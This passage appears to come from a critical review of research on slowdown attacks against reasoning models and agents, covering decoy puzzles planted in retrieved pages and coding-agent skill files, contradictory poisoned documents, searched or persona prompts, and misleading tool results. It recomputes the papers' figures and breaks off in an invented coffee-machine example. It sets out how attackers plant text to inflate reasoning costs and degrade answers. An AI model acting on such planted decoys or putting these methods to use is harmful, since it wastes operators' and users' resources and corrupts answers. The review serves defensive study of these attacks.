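| General, hand-written | 7,313 (9.7×) | 2,872 (4.0×) |
| Fitted, after the search | 5,850 (7.8×) | 6,980 (9.8×) |
| General, after the search | 13,555 (18×) | 7,489 (10.5×) |

Kumar and colleagues report factors of 4.8× and 5.9× for R1's two fitted decoys, but dividing the average counts gives 2.6× and 9.8×. They may have averaged the factors for individual questions, and with only five questions that average can differ a lot from the ratio of the average counts. A sample this small can reliably show only large differences.

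Where the results differ widely, general decoys do better, at least on o1. They also take less work, because an attacker can put the same text on a thousand pages. But anyone who looks at a Wikipedia article will notice a request to solve an MDP in it, and Kumar and colleagues name poor concealment in the input as a limitation of the attack. After the search, fitted decoys did almost as well as general ones on R1, so an attacker who wants to avoid notice might not have to give up much effectiveness.

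### Results on nine models

The largest test used a general, hand-written MDP decoy, because running the search on so many models would have cost too much. The decoy added about 340 tokens to the input. The test covered FreshQA, which has long retrieved articles, SQuAD, which has easy questions about passages of around 120 tokens, and MuSR, which has three kinds of story that require deduction. The MuSR tasks are solving murder mysteries, finding objects that characters have moved, and assigning people to teams. This table shows the average reasoning tokens without and with the decoy for three of the five tasks, again with recomputed factors.

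| Model | FreshQA | SQuAD | Murder mysteries |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 570 → 7,150 (13×) | 160 → 7,440 (46×) | 1,300 → 7,710 (5.9×) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 550 → 3,190 (5.8×) | 220 → 4,450 (20×) | 380 → 710 (1.9×) |
| o3-mini | 560 → 2,180 (3.9×) | 140 → 4,900 (35×) | 650 → 4,920 (7.6×) |
| o4-mini | 100 → 3,680 (37×) | 390 → 3,310 (8.5×) | 390 → 3,710 (9.5×) |
| GPT-5 | 560 → 3,610 (6.4×) | 150 → 2,940 (20×) | 1,030 → 5,770 (5.6×) |
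| Gemini 2.5 | 450 → 5,820 (13×) | 160 → 6,120 (38×) | 1,180 → 5,680 (4.8×) |
| Claude 3.7 | 340 → 1,710 (5.0×) | 140 → 2,870 (20×) | 670 → 1,810 (2.7×) |
| Grok | 960 → 10,590 (11×) | 430 → 11,730 (27×) | 970 → 10,900 (11×) |
| Mistral | 1,050 → 3,600 (3.4×) | 260 → 3,490 (13×) | 800 → 3,980 (5.0×) |

The headline result, o1's 46× amplification on SQuAD, mostly reflects how little o1 reasons about SQuAD questions without the decoy. The decoy added about 7,300 reasoning tokens on SQuAD and between 6,400 and 6,600 on each of the other four tasks, where the factors range from 5.9× to 13×. So for o1 the decoy adds a roughly fixed number of tokens whatever the user asks, and the amplification factor is large when the user's question is easy. Damage estimates should therefore be based on the tokens added, since multiplying a whole bill by 46 would greatly overstate the damage.

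Other models were less consistent. R1 generated over 4,000 extra tokens on SQuAD but only 160 to 330 on the three story tasks, so it seems to have mostly ignored the decoy there. Document length can't explain this, because the decoy did lengthen R1's reasoning on FreshQA's much longer articles.

A few entries need care:

- The o4-mini baselines for FreshQA and SQuAD look swapped. Kumar and colleagues print factors of 9× and 36×, which fit reasonably well if the 390 belongs to FreshQA and the 100 to SQuAD.
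- Claude 3.7's token counts for object placement and team allocation are identical in every row, including the length of the input, so one set is probably a copy of the other.
- Grok's input grew by about 4,700 tokens on the murder mysteries, against 340 for the other models. It may have received a longer decoy, so its high counts don't show that it is the easiest to slow down.

The text is also inconsistent about MuSR. The abstract gives a maximum of 12×, which matches o4-mini's result on object placement (290 to 3,530 tokens). The introduction gives 11×, 8× and 7× for the three tasks. These are Grok's results, and they are not the highest for every task.

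### Whether the answer really stays correct

The decoy problems had little effect on accuracy in most cases. On FreshQA, accuracy fell by one percentage point on average across the nine models, and no model lost more than four points. On SQuAD, only Grok's accuracy fell much, from 100% to 90%.

The decoy did more harm on the murder mysteries, where eight of the nine models became less accurate and the average change was a loss of 5.6 points. Claude 3.7 fell from 80% to 66%. Every accuracy score on MuSR is a multiple of 2%, which suggests about 50 questions per task, so a single model's fall could be partly chance, but chance is less likely to explain falls in eight of nine models. The decoy also seems to act as a mild distractor when the question takes some deduction, though the average losses on the other two story tasks were less than two points.

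Zhu and colleagues found a much bigger problem when they tried OverThink's decoy on programming tasks. On 150 problems from BigCodeBench, QwQ-32B's average response grew from 4,181 tokens to 12,511, while its accuracy fell from 66.7% to 15.3%. Qwen3-32B's accuracy also fell to 15.3%, from 64.7%. Users would notice such large drops immediately. But the attack worked as intended against OpenAI's o3-mini on HumanEval, where the response grew from 822 tokens to 9,096 and accuracy rose slightly, from 93% to 96%.

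Zhu and colleagues were promoting a rival attack and had no reason to tune OverThink for each model, so their results may understate what a determined attacker could do. Still, the results suggest that whether the answer stays correct depends on the model and the task. A smaller open model may be unable to stop working on the puzzle once it has started.

The same experiments give another reason to be wary of large factors. On the 2024 AIME competition problems, which o3-mini already answered at length, the decoy lengthened its average response from 6,255 tokens to 9,775, or 1.6×. Qwen3-32B's responses to those problems shrank from 12,090 tokens to 10,989. An attacker is more likely to get a large relative increase in applications where people ask easy questions.

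### Practising on a different model

Kumar and colleagues also tested decoys that the search had found on one model against another. Decoys found on o1 multiplied R1's reasoning tokens by 12.0, more than the 10.5 for decoys found on R1 itself. Decoys found on R1 multiplied o1's reasoning tokens by 11.4.

Decoys developed on the small model o1-mini transferred less well. They raised o1-mini's own token count 16.8×, but o1's only 2.9× and R1's only 7.5×. CatAttack's approach of searching on a cheap model and attacking an expensive one may therefore work less well for decoys, or at least the choice of cheap model matters. Anyone can download R1, so an attacker could have used it to prepare decoys for o1 without sending OpenAI any suspicious queries. All three models are now old, and good transfer between them doesn't guarantee good transfer between current models.

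### Decoys in pictures

The image tests are much less impressive. Kumar and colleagues made 30 pictures of everyday things such as cars, fruit and animals. Half were plain, and the other half included extra material, such as facts in several languages or a piece of abstract art to interpret. In the examples they print, they asked GPT-5 what the user should know about an apple or a cat.

The model used 576 reasoning tokens for a plain apple and up to 1,664 for a cluttered one, or 2.9× as many, though the abstract gives a maximum of 2.7×. For cats, the count at most doubled, from 704 to 1,408.

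Some of the extra reasoning may be a normal response to the picture rather than the effect of an attack. If a user uploads a poster covered in facts about cats and asks what to know about cats, the model should read the poster. GPT-5 matched its answers to the picture, focusing on cat care when given the plain picture and listing bones, muscles and night vision when given the poster. A fairer test would compare the decoy pictures with equally crowded ones that contain no puzzle.

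Crowding alone is probably not enough, though. *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (2026), which studies robots that use a vision-language model to interpret camera images, reports that arbitrary text in a scene doesn't reliably lengthen the model's reasoning. The text has to make the task seem to require more thought, and combining several kinds of demand worked much better than a single sentence. This agrees with the results for written decoys.

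### Coding agents

Coding agents are a natural target because they read a lot of text that their users haven't checked. Kumar and colleagues built 90 poisoned samples and 90 clean ones for comparison. The decoy was in a skill file in 30 of the poisoned samples, in a README file (the introduction to a software project) in another 30, and in the code itself in the remaining 30. The agents mostly had to write small Python applications, such as a blackjack game. The decoy was usually a Markov decision process (MDP).

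The largest increases in reasoning tokens were 2.8× for Anthropic's Claude Code, 4.3× for OpenAI's Codex and 12.7× for the open-source agent OpenCode. The OpenCode increase, which came from poisoned skill files, is the highest in the paper's results, although the abstract gives a maximum of 17×. All the finished programs passed their unit tests, which are small automatic checks of whether code works, so a developer who judged the agents by those tests would have had no reason to suspect anything.

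These are maximum values, so a typical poisoned file had a smaller effect. They can't be used to rank the underlying models, because each agent also includes the program that runs the model and decides which files it sees and when.

Kumar and colleagues observed that coding agents sometimes wrote a script to solve the MDP instead of doing the arithmetic in their reasoning, an option that a chatbot may lack. A short script can replace thousands of reasoning tokens, so puzzles that a computer solves easily may be poor decoys for agents that can run code. The attack still adds time and expense, because the agent has to write the script, run it and read the result.

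### Newer models

According to the abstract, newer generations of models use up to 2.3 times as many reasoning tokens and are therefore more vulnerable to OverThink. Higher prices per token are also part of the argument. Kumar and colleagues' data are mixed on the separate question of whether newer models do more unnecessary work.

Under attack on FreshQA, o3-mini used 2,180 reasoning tokens and GPT-5 used 3,610, which is 1.7 times as many (the paper reports 1.3). On SQuAD, o3-mini used more, at 4,900 tokens compared with 2,940 for GPT-5. The table lists the reasoning tokens used under attack by four OpenAI models on all five tasks.

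| Model | FreshQA | SQuAD | Murder mysteries | Object placement | Team allocation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 7,150 | 7,440 | 7,710 | 7,320 | 7,540 |
| o3-mini | 2,180 | 4,900 | 4,920 | 4,370 | 4,430 |
| o4-mini | 3,680 | 3,310 | 3,710 | 3,530 | 3,720 |
| GPT-5 | 3,610 | 2,940 | 5,770 | 4,280 | 6,180 |

Newer models used fewer tokens than older models of the same class on most tasks. GPT-5 used fewer than the older flagship o1 on all five tasks, and o4-mini used fewer than its predecessor o3-mini on four. GPT-5 did use about 10% more tokens than o3-mini on average, but GPT-5 was a flagship and o3-mini a small, cheap model, so the two are not closely comparable.

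Zhu and colleagues' results for o3 are the strongest evidence against a general trend towards greater vulnerability. On HumanEval, the same decoy puzzle lengthened o3-mini's responses elevenfold but o3's only from 757 to 787 tokens. On the harder programming problems, o3's responses grew from 1,526 to 1,921 tokens. Zhu and colleagues think o3 recognised the puzzle as irrelevant and ignored it.

Decoys can still work on newer models. Zhu and colleagues used a fixed template, and a model that ignores one template may still spend tokens on another. *ReasoningBomb* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used decoys in retrieved text as a baseline for its own attack, and on GPT-5 and MiniMax-M2 the decoys drew more tokens than the paper's own prompts did. Liu and colleagues object that such decoys need long inputs (about 1,355 tokens in their tests), which lowers the number of output tokens per input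 token. That matters to an attacker who has to send every prompt, but much less to one who leaves a decoy on a web page, because the application fetches the page and its operator pays for the input.

Kumar and colleagues also compare Claude 3.7 with Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic has since followed with Fable 5.2. The ratio between o3-mini and GPT-5 is below 2.3×, so that figure presumably comes from the Claude models. Claude 3.7 used 1,710 tokens under attack on FreshQA, the fewest of the nine models. If the 2.3× refers to the same test, Fable 5 used about 3,900 tokens, close to GPT-5 and o4-mini and far below o1. Fable 5 may be more prone to working on the decoy, or it may reason for longer about everything, which would raise its count even if the decoy added no more work than before.

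## Contradictions and machine-searched prompts that delay stopping

A decoy problem takes a long time to solve, but the model can stop once it finds the answer. Other attacks remove that stopping point by including facts that contradict each other or leaving out something needed to solve the problem. The model's checks then keep failing, and it may keep starting again. A person would soon object that the question makes no sense. Reasoning models can do that too, but they often try many other readings first, perhaps because they learned to reason on problems that nearly always had an answer.

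### Contradictions in retrieved documents

Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *CODE*, planted contradictions in the documents that a question-answering system retrieves. The name stands for Contradiction-Based Deliberation Extension. For each question, three language-model agents produce one poisoned document:

1. An "architect" writes three statements that give different numbers as the answer, each with a plausible reason, such as a different way of counting. It adds a claim about how many of the three are true, which conflicts with the evidence in the document.
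2. A "weaver" turns this plan into fluent text that stays close enough to the question for the search system to retrieve it.
3. A "style adapter" rewrites the text, tries each version on the target model and generally keeps the one that uses the most reasoning tokens.

The researchers tested five models on 200 questions from each of two benchmarks, HotpotQA and MuSiQue. The questions require facts from several documents and have numerical answers. The table shows average reasoning tokens and accuracy for the same system without the poisoned document (the baseline) and with it.

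| Model | HotpotQA tokens | HotpotQA accuracy | MuSiQue tokens | MuSiQue accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 383 → 7,996 (21×) | 50% → 75% | 638 → 8,721 (14×) | 35% → 69% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1,549 → 10,721 (6.9×) | 57% → 72% | 2,274 → 12,525 (5.5×) | 42% → 70% |
| Qwen-Plus | 2,252 → 55,665 (25×) | 54% → 78% | 3,270 → 70,575 (22×) | 39% → 70% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 941 → 9,795 (10×) | 50% → 62% | 1,276 → 10,275 (8.1×) | 41% → 56% |
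| GPT-5.1 | 447 → 3,376 (7.5×) | 72% → 81% | 970 → 5,164 (5.3×) | 51% → 70% |

Zhang, Jia and colleagues describe accuracy under attack as comparable to normal, but it rose in all ten cases, by up to 34 points, probably because the poisoned documents contain the answer. According to the paper's appendix, the attack sets the number in one of the three statements equal to a "reference claim" for the question. If that claim is the correct answer, the poisoned document supplies what the model often failed to find in the clean ones. The experiment therefore doesn't show that accuracy holds up when the attacker doesn't know the answer. If all three planted numbers were wrong, the model might well return one of them.

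The attacker also has to know the question. The search system retrieved the poisoned document every time, but the agents wrote each document for a single question.

It is also unclear how much of the effect comes from the contradiction. The researchers compared a poisoned document with no extra document, and a passage about three ways of counting might lengthen the reasoning even if it contained no contradiction. They do show that the contradictory draft accounts for most of the increase and the style rewriting for less. On DeepSeek-V3.2, going from three conflicting statements to four raised the token count from 7,446 to 8,460, but it also made the document longer.

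### Maths problems with no answer

*Inducing Overthink* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), describes an attack that corrupts the question itself. A genetic algorithm, a search method that imitates evolution, splits maths problems into premises and a final question, then swaps questions between problems and moves, deletes or adds premises. It keeps the versions that score best and repeats the process. In one example, a problem about roses in a vase ends up asking about pencils and crayons.

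The headline result, an output 26.1 times longer, comes from comparing DeepSeek-R1's longest response to ten problems from the MATH benchmark (467 tokens) with its longest response after the search (12,206 tokens). The next table gives the average lengths on MATH for all four models. "Missing premise" refers to an existing set of problems from which people removed a necessary fact by hand.

| Model | Original | Missing premise | Genetic algorithm |
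|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 355 | 4,323 | 8,817 (25×) |
| Qwen3-Thinking | 3,618 | 7,184 | 13,007 (3.6×) |
| OpenAI o3 | 416 | 1,177 | 1,618 (3.9×) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2,889 | 8,043 | 12,147 (4.2×) |

Deleting one fact accounted for much of the increase in length. It made R1's responses 12 times longer, and the search roughly doubled that. On the other models, the search produced responses 1.4 to 1.8 times as long as those to the problems with a missing premise.

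R1's 26.1× increase also depends on an oddly low baseline. R1 averaged 355 tokens on these problems, but 1,259 on MATH problems in another of the paper's tests. An appendix repeats the experiment ten times, without naming the model. The average response grew from 2,445 tokens to 19,828 (8.1×), and the longest response in each run grew, on average, from 9,952 to 29,632 (3.0×). The attack produced longer responses than both baselines in every run, but the 26.1× figure greatly overstates its usual effect.

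The paper doesn't report accuracy, which would mean little because the corrupted problems usually have no correct answer. This isn't a slowdown attack by the definition used so far, since nobody could get the original answer from the altered question. The method suits an attacker who submits the prompt themselves and doesn't care about the answer.

The search scores each version by the length of the reasoning and the number of hesitation words, such as "wait" and "perhaps". Wang and colleagues argue that this works better than scoring by length alone. On MATH, the best combination averaged 18,315 tokens, against 6,258 for length alone, but on the school maths problems of GSM8K, some combinations did worse than length alone. With so few problems in each run, part of the difference may be noise. Counting hesitation words is harder on a model like o3, which hides its raw reasoning, but an attacker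 could get around that by searching on an open model. Problems evolved on the small Qwen3-14B lengthened the four larger models' responses by 1.7× to 9.3×.

### Searching by length, gradients and prediction

In *ThinkTrap*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) scored prompts only by the length of the output they produced. Their program represents a short prompt as a list of numbers, which it can change gradually, and uses a public model's vocabulary to turn the numbers back into text. It sends each candidate to the target model and moves towards those that get the longest outputs. The attack needs only ordinary queries. Finding an effective prompt used 10,000 to 100,000 tokens and cost less than 50 cents in the examples given.

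The researchers, who presented the work at the 2026 Network and Distributed System Security Symposium (NDSS), report that ThinkTrap beat four other methods on seven of eight models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. However, they capped outputs at 4,096 tokens in these tests and gave no figures for ordinary prompts, so no amplification factor can be calculated. Reaching the cap isn't very impressive for a reasoning model, since R1 averaged 18,136 tokens on ordinary competition maths problems in the tests that Liu and colleagues ran for ReasoningBomb.

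ThinkTrap's prompts also transferred poorly to unrelated models. Prompts found on a small Llama model distilled from R1 worked fairly well on other models trained on R1's outputs, but unrelated models mostly wrote fewer than 800 tokens. This suggests that the weakness came from the training data the R1-trained models shared, and that an attacker would need a new search for most targets.

An attacker with full access to a model can use its gradients to search for tokens that prolong its output. In *Excessive Reasoning Attack on Reasoning LLMs*, Si, Li and colleagues (2025) used this method to search for ten tokens to add to the end of a maths problem. They favoured tokens that made the model more likely to reproduce an unusually long sample response, to begin sentences with words such as "Wait", and to put off ending its reasoning and its answer.

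On 50 GSM8K problems, the suffixes increased the average reasoning of a Llama model distilled from R1 from 574 tokens to 1,914, and its accuracy rose from 70% to 92%. A distilled Qwen model's reasoning grew from 169 tokens to 1,531, and its accuracy rose from 82% to 88%. The suffixes don't supply the answer, so some of the extra reasoning was probably useful to these small models. Among larger models, the same suffixes multiplied the reasoning of o1-mini and o3-mini by 1.8 to 2.9, but that of R1 and QwQ-32B by at most 1.3, and some made it shorter.

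Si and colleagues also tested CatAttack's sentence about cats as a baseline. It lengthened the reasoning slightly, to 668 tokens on the Llama model and 237 on the Qwen model, and both models scored two points higher with it. That result is consistent with the doubts about the cat sentence, although 50 problems are too few to detect a small effect.

Every search that runs the target model slows down as its prompts improve, because the model reasons for longer in each test. In one measurement by Liu and colleagues, the time for a single test rose from 23 seconds to 191. ReasoningBomb avoids this delay by using a small network that predicts, from the internal state of a substitute model, how long that model would reason. It then uses reinforcement learning to train another model to write short puzzles that are predicted to cause long reasoning, and adds a reward for variety.

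In the version with the longest outputs, ReasoningBomb's puzzles drew an average of 18,759 output tokens from ten models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 24,701, Gemini 3 Pro 21,646 and GPT-5 6,783, though these three received 15 puzzles each. The same ten models averaged 1,158 tokens on short factual questions and 4,267 on trickier everyday ones. The paper's claim of "6–7×" more tokens than benign queries is correct if the puzzles are compared with the average of those two sets.

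Its other headline figure, 286.7×, is the ratio of output length to prompt length, so it is not an amplification factor in this sense. The short factual questions already have a ratio of 36×.

Much simpler methods achieved most of the same effect. Competition maths problems elicited 11,926 tokens, and puzzles from a small model without the attack training elicited 13,904. The training therefore increased the token count by about 35% over what an attacker could get by asking a free model for a hard puzzle.

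### Prompts that need no search

ExtendAttack, which replaces characters with numbers in different bases, needs no feedback from the target. Zhu and colleagues found that it more than doubled the length of o3's responses to short programming tasks, but increased it only 1.4× on competition maths, where o3 already wrote about 9,000 tokens. As with decoys, the extra work makes less difference to a response that is already long.

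Persona prompts don't need a search either. In *From Role Prompt to Infinite Thinking*, Mou, Ni and colleagues (2026) had a language model identify what was difficult about each task and then invent a character likely to struggle with it, such as an anxious novice who checks everything twice. They put the character's description before the task, and the target model worked in character. Total output grew by 2.5× to 7.6× on four reasoning models. The largest increase in any single case was 207.64×.

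The researchers ran ExtendAttack on the same models, some of which are much newer than those most other papers on these attacks test. Each cell gives the average number of reasoning tokens, then the average number of tokens in the visible answer.

| Model | No attack | Persona prompt | ExtendAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 3,643 + 374 | 5,422 + 16,848 | 8,122 + 483 |
| GPT-5 nano | 2,996 + 344 | 7,093 + 1,385 | 9,015 + 103 |
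| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 1,253 + 683 | 8,788 + 5,997 | 6,363 + 587 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4,139 + 306 | 11,979 + 10,531 | 19,082 + 340 |

Persona prompts produced the most total tokens on three of the four models, but a large part of the increase was in the visible answer. On Qwen 3.5 Plus, the answer became 45 times longer while the reasoning grew by only 50%. ExtendAttack produced more reasoning on every model except Gemini 3.5 Flash and kept the answers short. A user would immediately notice a 17,000-token answer, so persona prompts are useful mainly when the user is the attacker. They could also affect users who unknowingly copy such a prompt from the internet.

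### Hostile users and third parties

The attacker may be a hostile user who submits the attack as their own request, or a third party who plants text that ends up in someone else's request. The table compares the attacks by type of attacker and by the access they need. Its amplification figures are based on average lengths.

| Attack | Access needed | Who must send the text | Amplification | Effect on accuracy |
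|---|---|---|---|---|
| CODE | Adding a document to the collection, plus queries to the target | Third party | 5.3× to 25× | Rises 9 to 34 points, probably because the document contains the answer |
| Genetic algorithm | Queries to the target or a substitute | Hostile user | 1.3× to 25× | Not measured; the original question is lost |
| ReasoningBomb | Internals of a substitute model | Hostile user | About 6× to 7× | Not measured; the puzzle is the request |
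| ThinkTrap | Queries to the target | Hostile user | No baseline | Not measured |
| Excessive Reasoning Attack | Internals of the target or a similar model | Tested as a user's prompt; planting proposed | 3.0× to 9.1× on the models searched | Between 2 points lower and 22 higher |
| ExtendAttack | None beyond sending a prompt | Tested as a user's prompt; planting proposed | 1.1× to 3.6× | Between 6 points lower and 4 higher |
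| Persona prompts | None beyond sending a prompt | Hostile user | 2.5× to 7.6× | Main comparison counts tokens only |

A hostile user doesn't need an accurate answer, but may have to pay for the attack. At GPT-6 Astra's price of $50 per million output tokens, a response of 18,759 tokens costs a user who pays by the token about 94 cents. The attack does more financial damage on a free service, a flat-rate subscription or an application whose operator pays for the model. Liu and colleagues designed ReasoningBomb with subscriptions in mind.

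A hostile user can also slow the service for everyone else, even if they pay for their own requests. In a simulation by Liu and colleagues, attack prompts made up 10% of requests but took 64% of the computing time, and the server handled half as many ordinary requests per minute. The simulated server processed one request at a time, unlike a large provider's, and allowed responses of up to 32,000 tokens. Li and colleagues reduced throughput to 1% of normal, but on their own servers. In one test, a server with four consumer graphics cards ran out of memory after about 80 attack prompts, sent at ten a minute. These results are more of a warning to organisations that host a model on modest hardware than to large AI companies, which can also limit or close an attacker's account.

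Closing accounts doesn't stop a third party who plants text, because the requests come from legitimate users. The operator or the user pays for them, and the attacker pays nothing more once the text is in place. But the attacker has much less control. The application has to retrieve the text, the text has to work alongside a question the attacker may not know, and the answer has to stay good enough that nobody investigates. Of the seven attacks in the table, only CODE used planted text in its main tests. Si et al. and Zhu et al. describe planting as a possible use, but their benchmark tests altered the user's prompt.

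The same distinction matters for a comparison by Kumar and colleagues, in which ReasoningBomb raised o1's reasoning tokens by only about 1.1×. ReasoningBomb's prompts are just puzzles, without the reason that OverThink's decoys include for solving them before answering the user. A model that finds such a puzzle in a retrieved document can ignore it as irrelevant and answer the user's question, but when a hostile user submits the puzzle directly, solving it is the task.

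The 1.1× is therefore evidence that pasting ReasoningBomb's puzzles into a web page would have little effect, at least against o1. It doesn't measure how well the puzzles work as direct prompts. Liu and colleagues have no direct-prompt result for o1 either, because it wasn't among the ten models they tested.

OverThink looked just as weak in some of Liu and colleagues' own tests. R1 wrote 1,067 tokens in response to OverThink's decoys and 21,538 in response to ReasoningBomb's puzzles, although the decoys did better on GPT-5. A fair comparison would require running both attacks on the same models, once as direct prompts and once as planted text.

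## Noisy and misleading tool results

An agent gets most of its information about a task from its tools. It can check a sum in its own reasoning, but it has to query the airline's system to find out how many suitcases a passenger has booked, and the result is usually its only evidence.

A stray sentence in a maths problem leaves the agent better off, because the problem still contains everything the model needs and the model can test its answer against it. After a misleading tool result, there may be nothing to test against. The agent also acts on the result, so it affects the next search, the next call and everything those return. Suppose that each tool result had a 2% chance of sending an agent off course, and that the agent never recovered. Over 30 steps, the chance of going wrong would be

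1 − (1 − 0.02)³⁰ ≈ 45%.

Real agents recover from some mistakes, so this overstates the danger, but it shows how a small risk per step adds up over a long task.

Experiments only partly support this account. Missing or misleading evidence in tool results does a lot of harm, but merely useless text does much less.

### Random text and lookalikes

Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, took 11 existing tests of document-based question answering, reasoning, alignment and tool use, and put irrelevant text before each question. They used three kinds of distractor:

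- random documents
- random chat history, taken from unrelated conversations with a chatbot
- "hard negatives", which resemble the question but don't help to answer it

Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote most of the hard negatives, and the researchers discarded any that changed or revealed the correct answer. Most distractors were over 12,000 tokens long. The table shows each model's combined score in percent.

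| Model | No distractor | Random documents | Random chat | Hard negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77.8 | 70.8 | 62.5 | 48.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.6 | 65.2 | 56.9 | 45.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 72.4 | 54.1 | 59.4 | 47.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 72.0 | 61.1 | 54.9 | 50.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 58.8 | 49.9 | 49.3 | 35.0 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 58.4 | 45.2 | 46.5 | 32.7 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 32.4 | 11.6 | 23.0 | 6.3 |

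The "up to 80%" in the abstract is the relative drop in the bottom row, from 32.4 to 6.3. The drop is so large in large part because the researchers use the harmonic mean, which a single very low score can pull down sharply. Most of the drop comes from the small Llama model's score of 0.8% on one tool-use test. An ordinary average of the same 11 results falls by 45%, from 48.5 to 26.8.

Scores on the retail part of TauBench, where the model acts as a customer service agent, dropped sharply even for strong models. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell from 74.8% to 70.4% with random documents, 40.0% with random chat and 25.2% with hard negatives. On the airline part, its score fell only from 52.0% to 44.0% with hard negatives. Both parts require a model to succeed on every one of several attempts, so occasional failures lower these scores more than they would lower ordinary accuracy.

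Distractors that resembled the question more closely led to longer reasoning and lower accuracy. Longer distractors did not lengthen the output, so the extra reasoning probably came from checking whether the text was relevant. Lee and colleagues also generated five answers to each question and sorted them by length. With hard negatives present, the longer answers were less accurate on every benchmark they tried. They describe this as extra reasoning hurting performance, but models that are already confused could equally be writing more.

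The researchers also tested the models as agents, with tools such as a document retriever and a calculator. The tools improved results on clean inputs, but with any of the three distractors the agents did worse than the same models without tools. The researchers suggest that agents trust retrieved text too readily, carry early mistakes into later steps and keep calling tools because of misleading context. These explanations are plausible, but the comparison doesn't separate their effects. The distractors were also at the start of the input rather than inside tool results, so the study is only indirect evidence about tool results.

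The paper's claim that "mere random distractors" cause misalignment needs correcting, because the scores it cites are from tests with hard negatives. On BBQ, a test of social bias, hard negatives lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 94.0% to 60.5% and R1's from 93.0% to 33.7%. With random documents, the two models still scored 90% and 87%.

To fix this, the researchers trained three open models with reinforcement learning, using two different rewards. The ordinary reward was only for correct answers, while Rationale-Aware Reward (RARE) also rewarded the model for picking out the useful passage in its reasoning. With hard negatives, the Llama model's combined score rose from 6.3 to 23.4 with the ordinary reward and to 25.6 with RARE, so RARE added only about two points. The smaller Qwen model's score rose from 24.6 to 31.5 with the ordinary reward and to 33.4 with RARE, but the main results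 table lists its score before training as 32.7, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. Prompting made little difference to either Qwen model, and fine-tuning on worked examples made both worse.

### Which tool noise does the damage

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentNoiseBench*, did alter the tool results themselves. They started from logs of real interactions and defined five kinds of user noise and five of tool noise. User noise includes ambiguous, contradictory or rambling requests. The paper illustrates tool noise with a lookup that should report one suitcase on a reservation:

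- A failed call returns an error message.
- An incomplete result leaves out fields such as the cabin class.
- An incorrect result reports three suitcases.
- A misleading result adds a note that passengers on similar routes can often bring extra bags for free.
- A redundant result adds useless details, such as a time zone and a log number.

The researchers used a language model to generate the noise. They optimised its prompt to make a strong reference agent fail while keeping each task solvable, then tested 24 models with noise from the same prompt. The next table shows average success rates across all model configurations in the paper's main results. τ²-Bench simulates customer service, and VitaBench simulates everyday errands such as food delivery. The search tests are HotpotQA and a similar set of multi-document questions.

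| Benchmark | Clean | User noise | Tool noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench | 63.6% | 56.5% | 41.8% |
| VitaBench | 41.4% | 33.5% | 31.8% |
| Search | 36.4% | Not tested | 29.2% |

The paper's headline result is an average score drop of 20.8%, which appears to be relative; in percentage points, the drops average about 11. On τ²-Bench, tool noise lowered scores three times as much as user noise. GPT-5.2, the newest OpenAI model in the test, fell from 81% to 72% with user noise and to 61% with tool noise. On VitaBench, the two kinds of noise lowered scores by nearly the same amount.

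Wang, Chen and colleagues explain the difference by saying that a model can often use common sense to repair a badly worded request but can't reconstruct a missing fact about the outside world. They also found that, for most models, noise did the most harm in the middle of a task. They suggest that the agent is still cautious early on and has few choices left by the end.

They also report that reasoning models were less robust than others in most scenarios, but their main table doesn't support this. Under tool noise, the reasoning configurations lost 31% of their score on τ²-Bench, while the others lost 38%. Reasoning models also lost less on VitaBench, and they lost more only on the search tests.

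The paper's findings for each kind of tool noise are the most relevant to padding. It describes redundant and incomplete tool results as relatively mild noise. These averages, in percent, come from its detailed tables for two kinds of task and for HotpotQA.

| Tool result | Retail | Delivery | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 72.0 | 48.1 | 34.9 |
| Redundant | 64.8 | 46.5 | 32.5 |
| Misleading | 51.9 | 45.6 | 32.5 |
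| Incomplete | 38.8 | 43.1 | 32.9 |
| Failed call | 31.7 | 20.7 | 20.4 |

Redundant results did indeed have a mild effect, lowering scores by two to seven points. Incomplete results had a mild effect on delivery and HotpotQA but cut the retail score almost in half. They also nearly halved the average on a fourth kind of task, visits to shops and restaurants, from 54.8% to 28.9%.

The table leaves out that fourth task and the airline task because their figures for redundancy look unreliable. On the fourth task, each of the 16 models has exactly the same score with redundant results as with clean ones, which is very unlikely in a real test. On the airline task, redundant results seem to do serious harm, but 15 of the 16 models have the same score as they do with redundant *user requests*, probably because someone copied a column.

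On the retail tasks, redundant text lowered the average by about eight points when it was in the user's request and by about seven when it was in tool results. Useless text therefore seems to do about the same harm in either place. The greater harm from tool noise comes mainly from results that are missing, wrong or misleading.

This suggests that pure padding lowers accuracy only modestly, at least when it is a few extra fields in a tidy record. The benchmark doesn't test pages of padding, and the random documents in *Lost in the Noise* cut R1's retail score from 63.9% to 36.1%. An attacker who wants wrong answers would do better with text that suggests a conclusion, like the note about free bags. Planting a whole task can also do more harm, as the distractor injection study found for function calling.

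Two other benchmarks differ on how much noisy results matter. Zheng, Wu and Chang (2026), in *ToolRobustBench*, tested seven models on single tool calls and found that altered tool outputs were the main cause of failure, ahead of confusing tool descriptions, unclear requests and faults during execution. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) reports that "observation" perturbations reduced accuracy by less than 5% across 21 mostly small models, while faults in how the environment responds reduced it by about 30%. The findings may differ only in terminology, because *AgentRobustBench* uses a formal model of decision-making in which an observation is anything the agent perceives, including a typo in the user's request.

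### An illustration: the coffee machine

In an invented example, an office manager asks an agent to order a replacement water filter for a coffee machine before noon so that it arrives the next day.

1. The agent searches for the machine's model number. The first result is a shop that sells the right filter. The second is a repair site with a warning that some machines from the same manufacturer had a faulty valve. The warning is true, but it concerns a different range.
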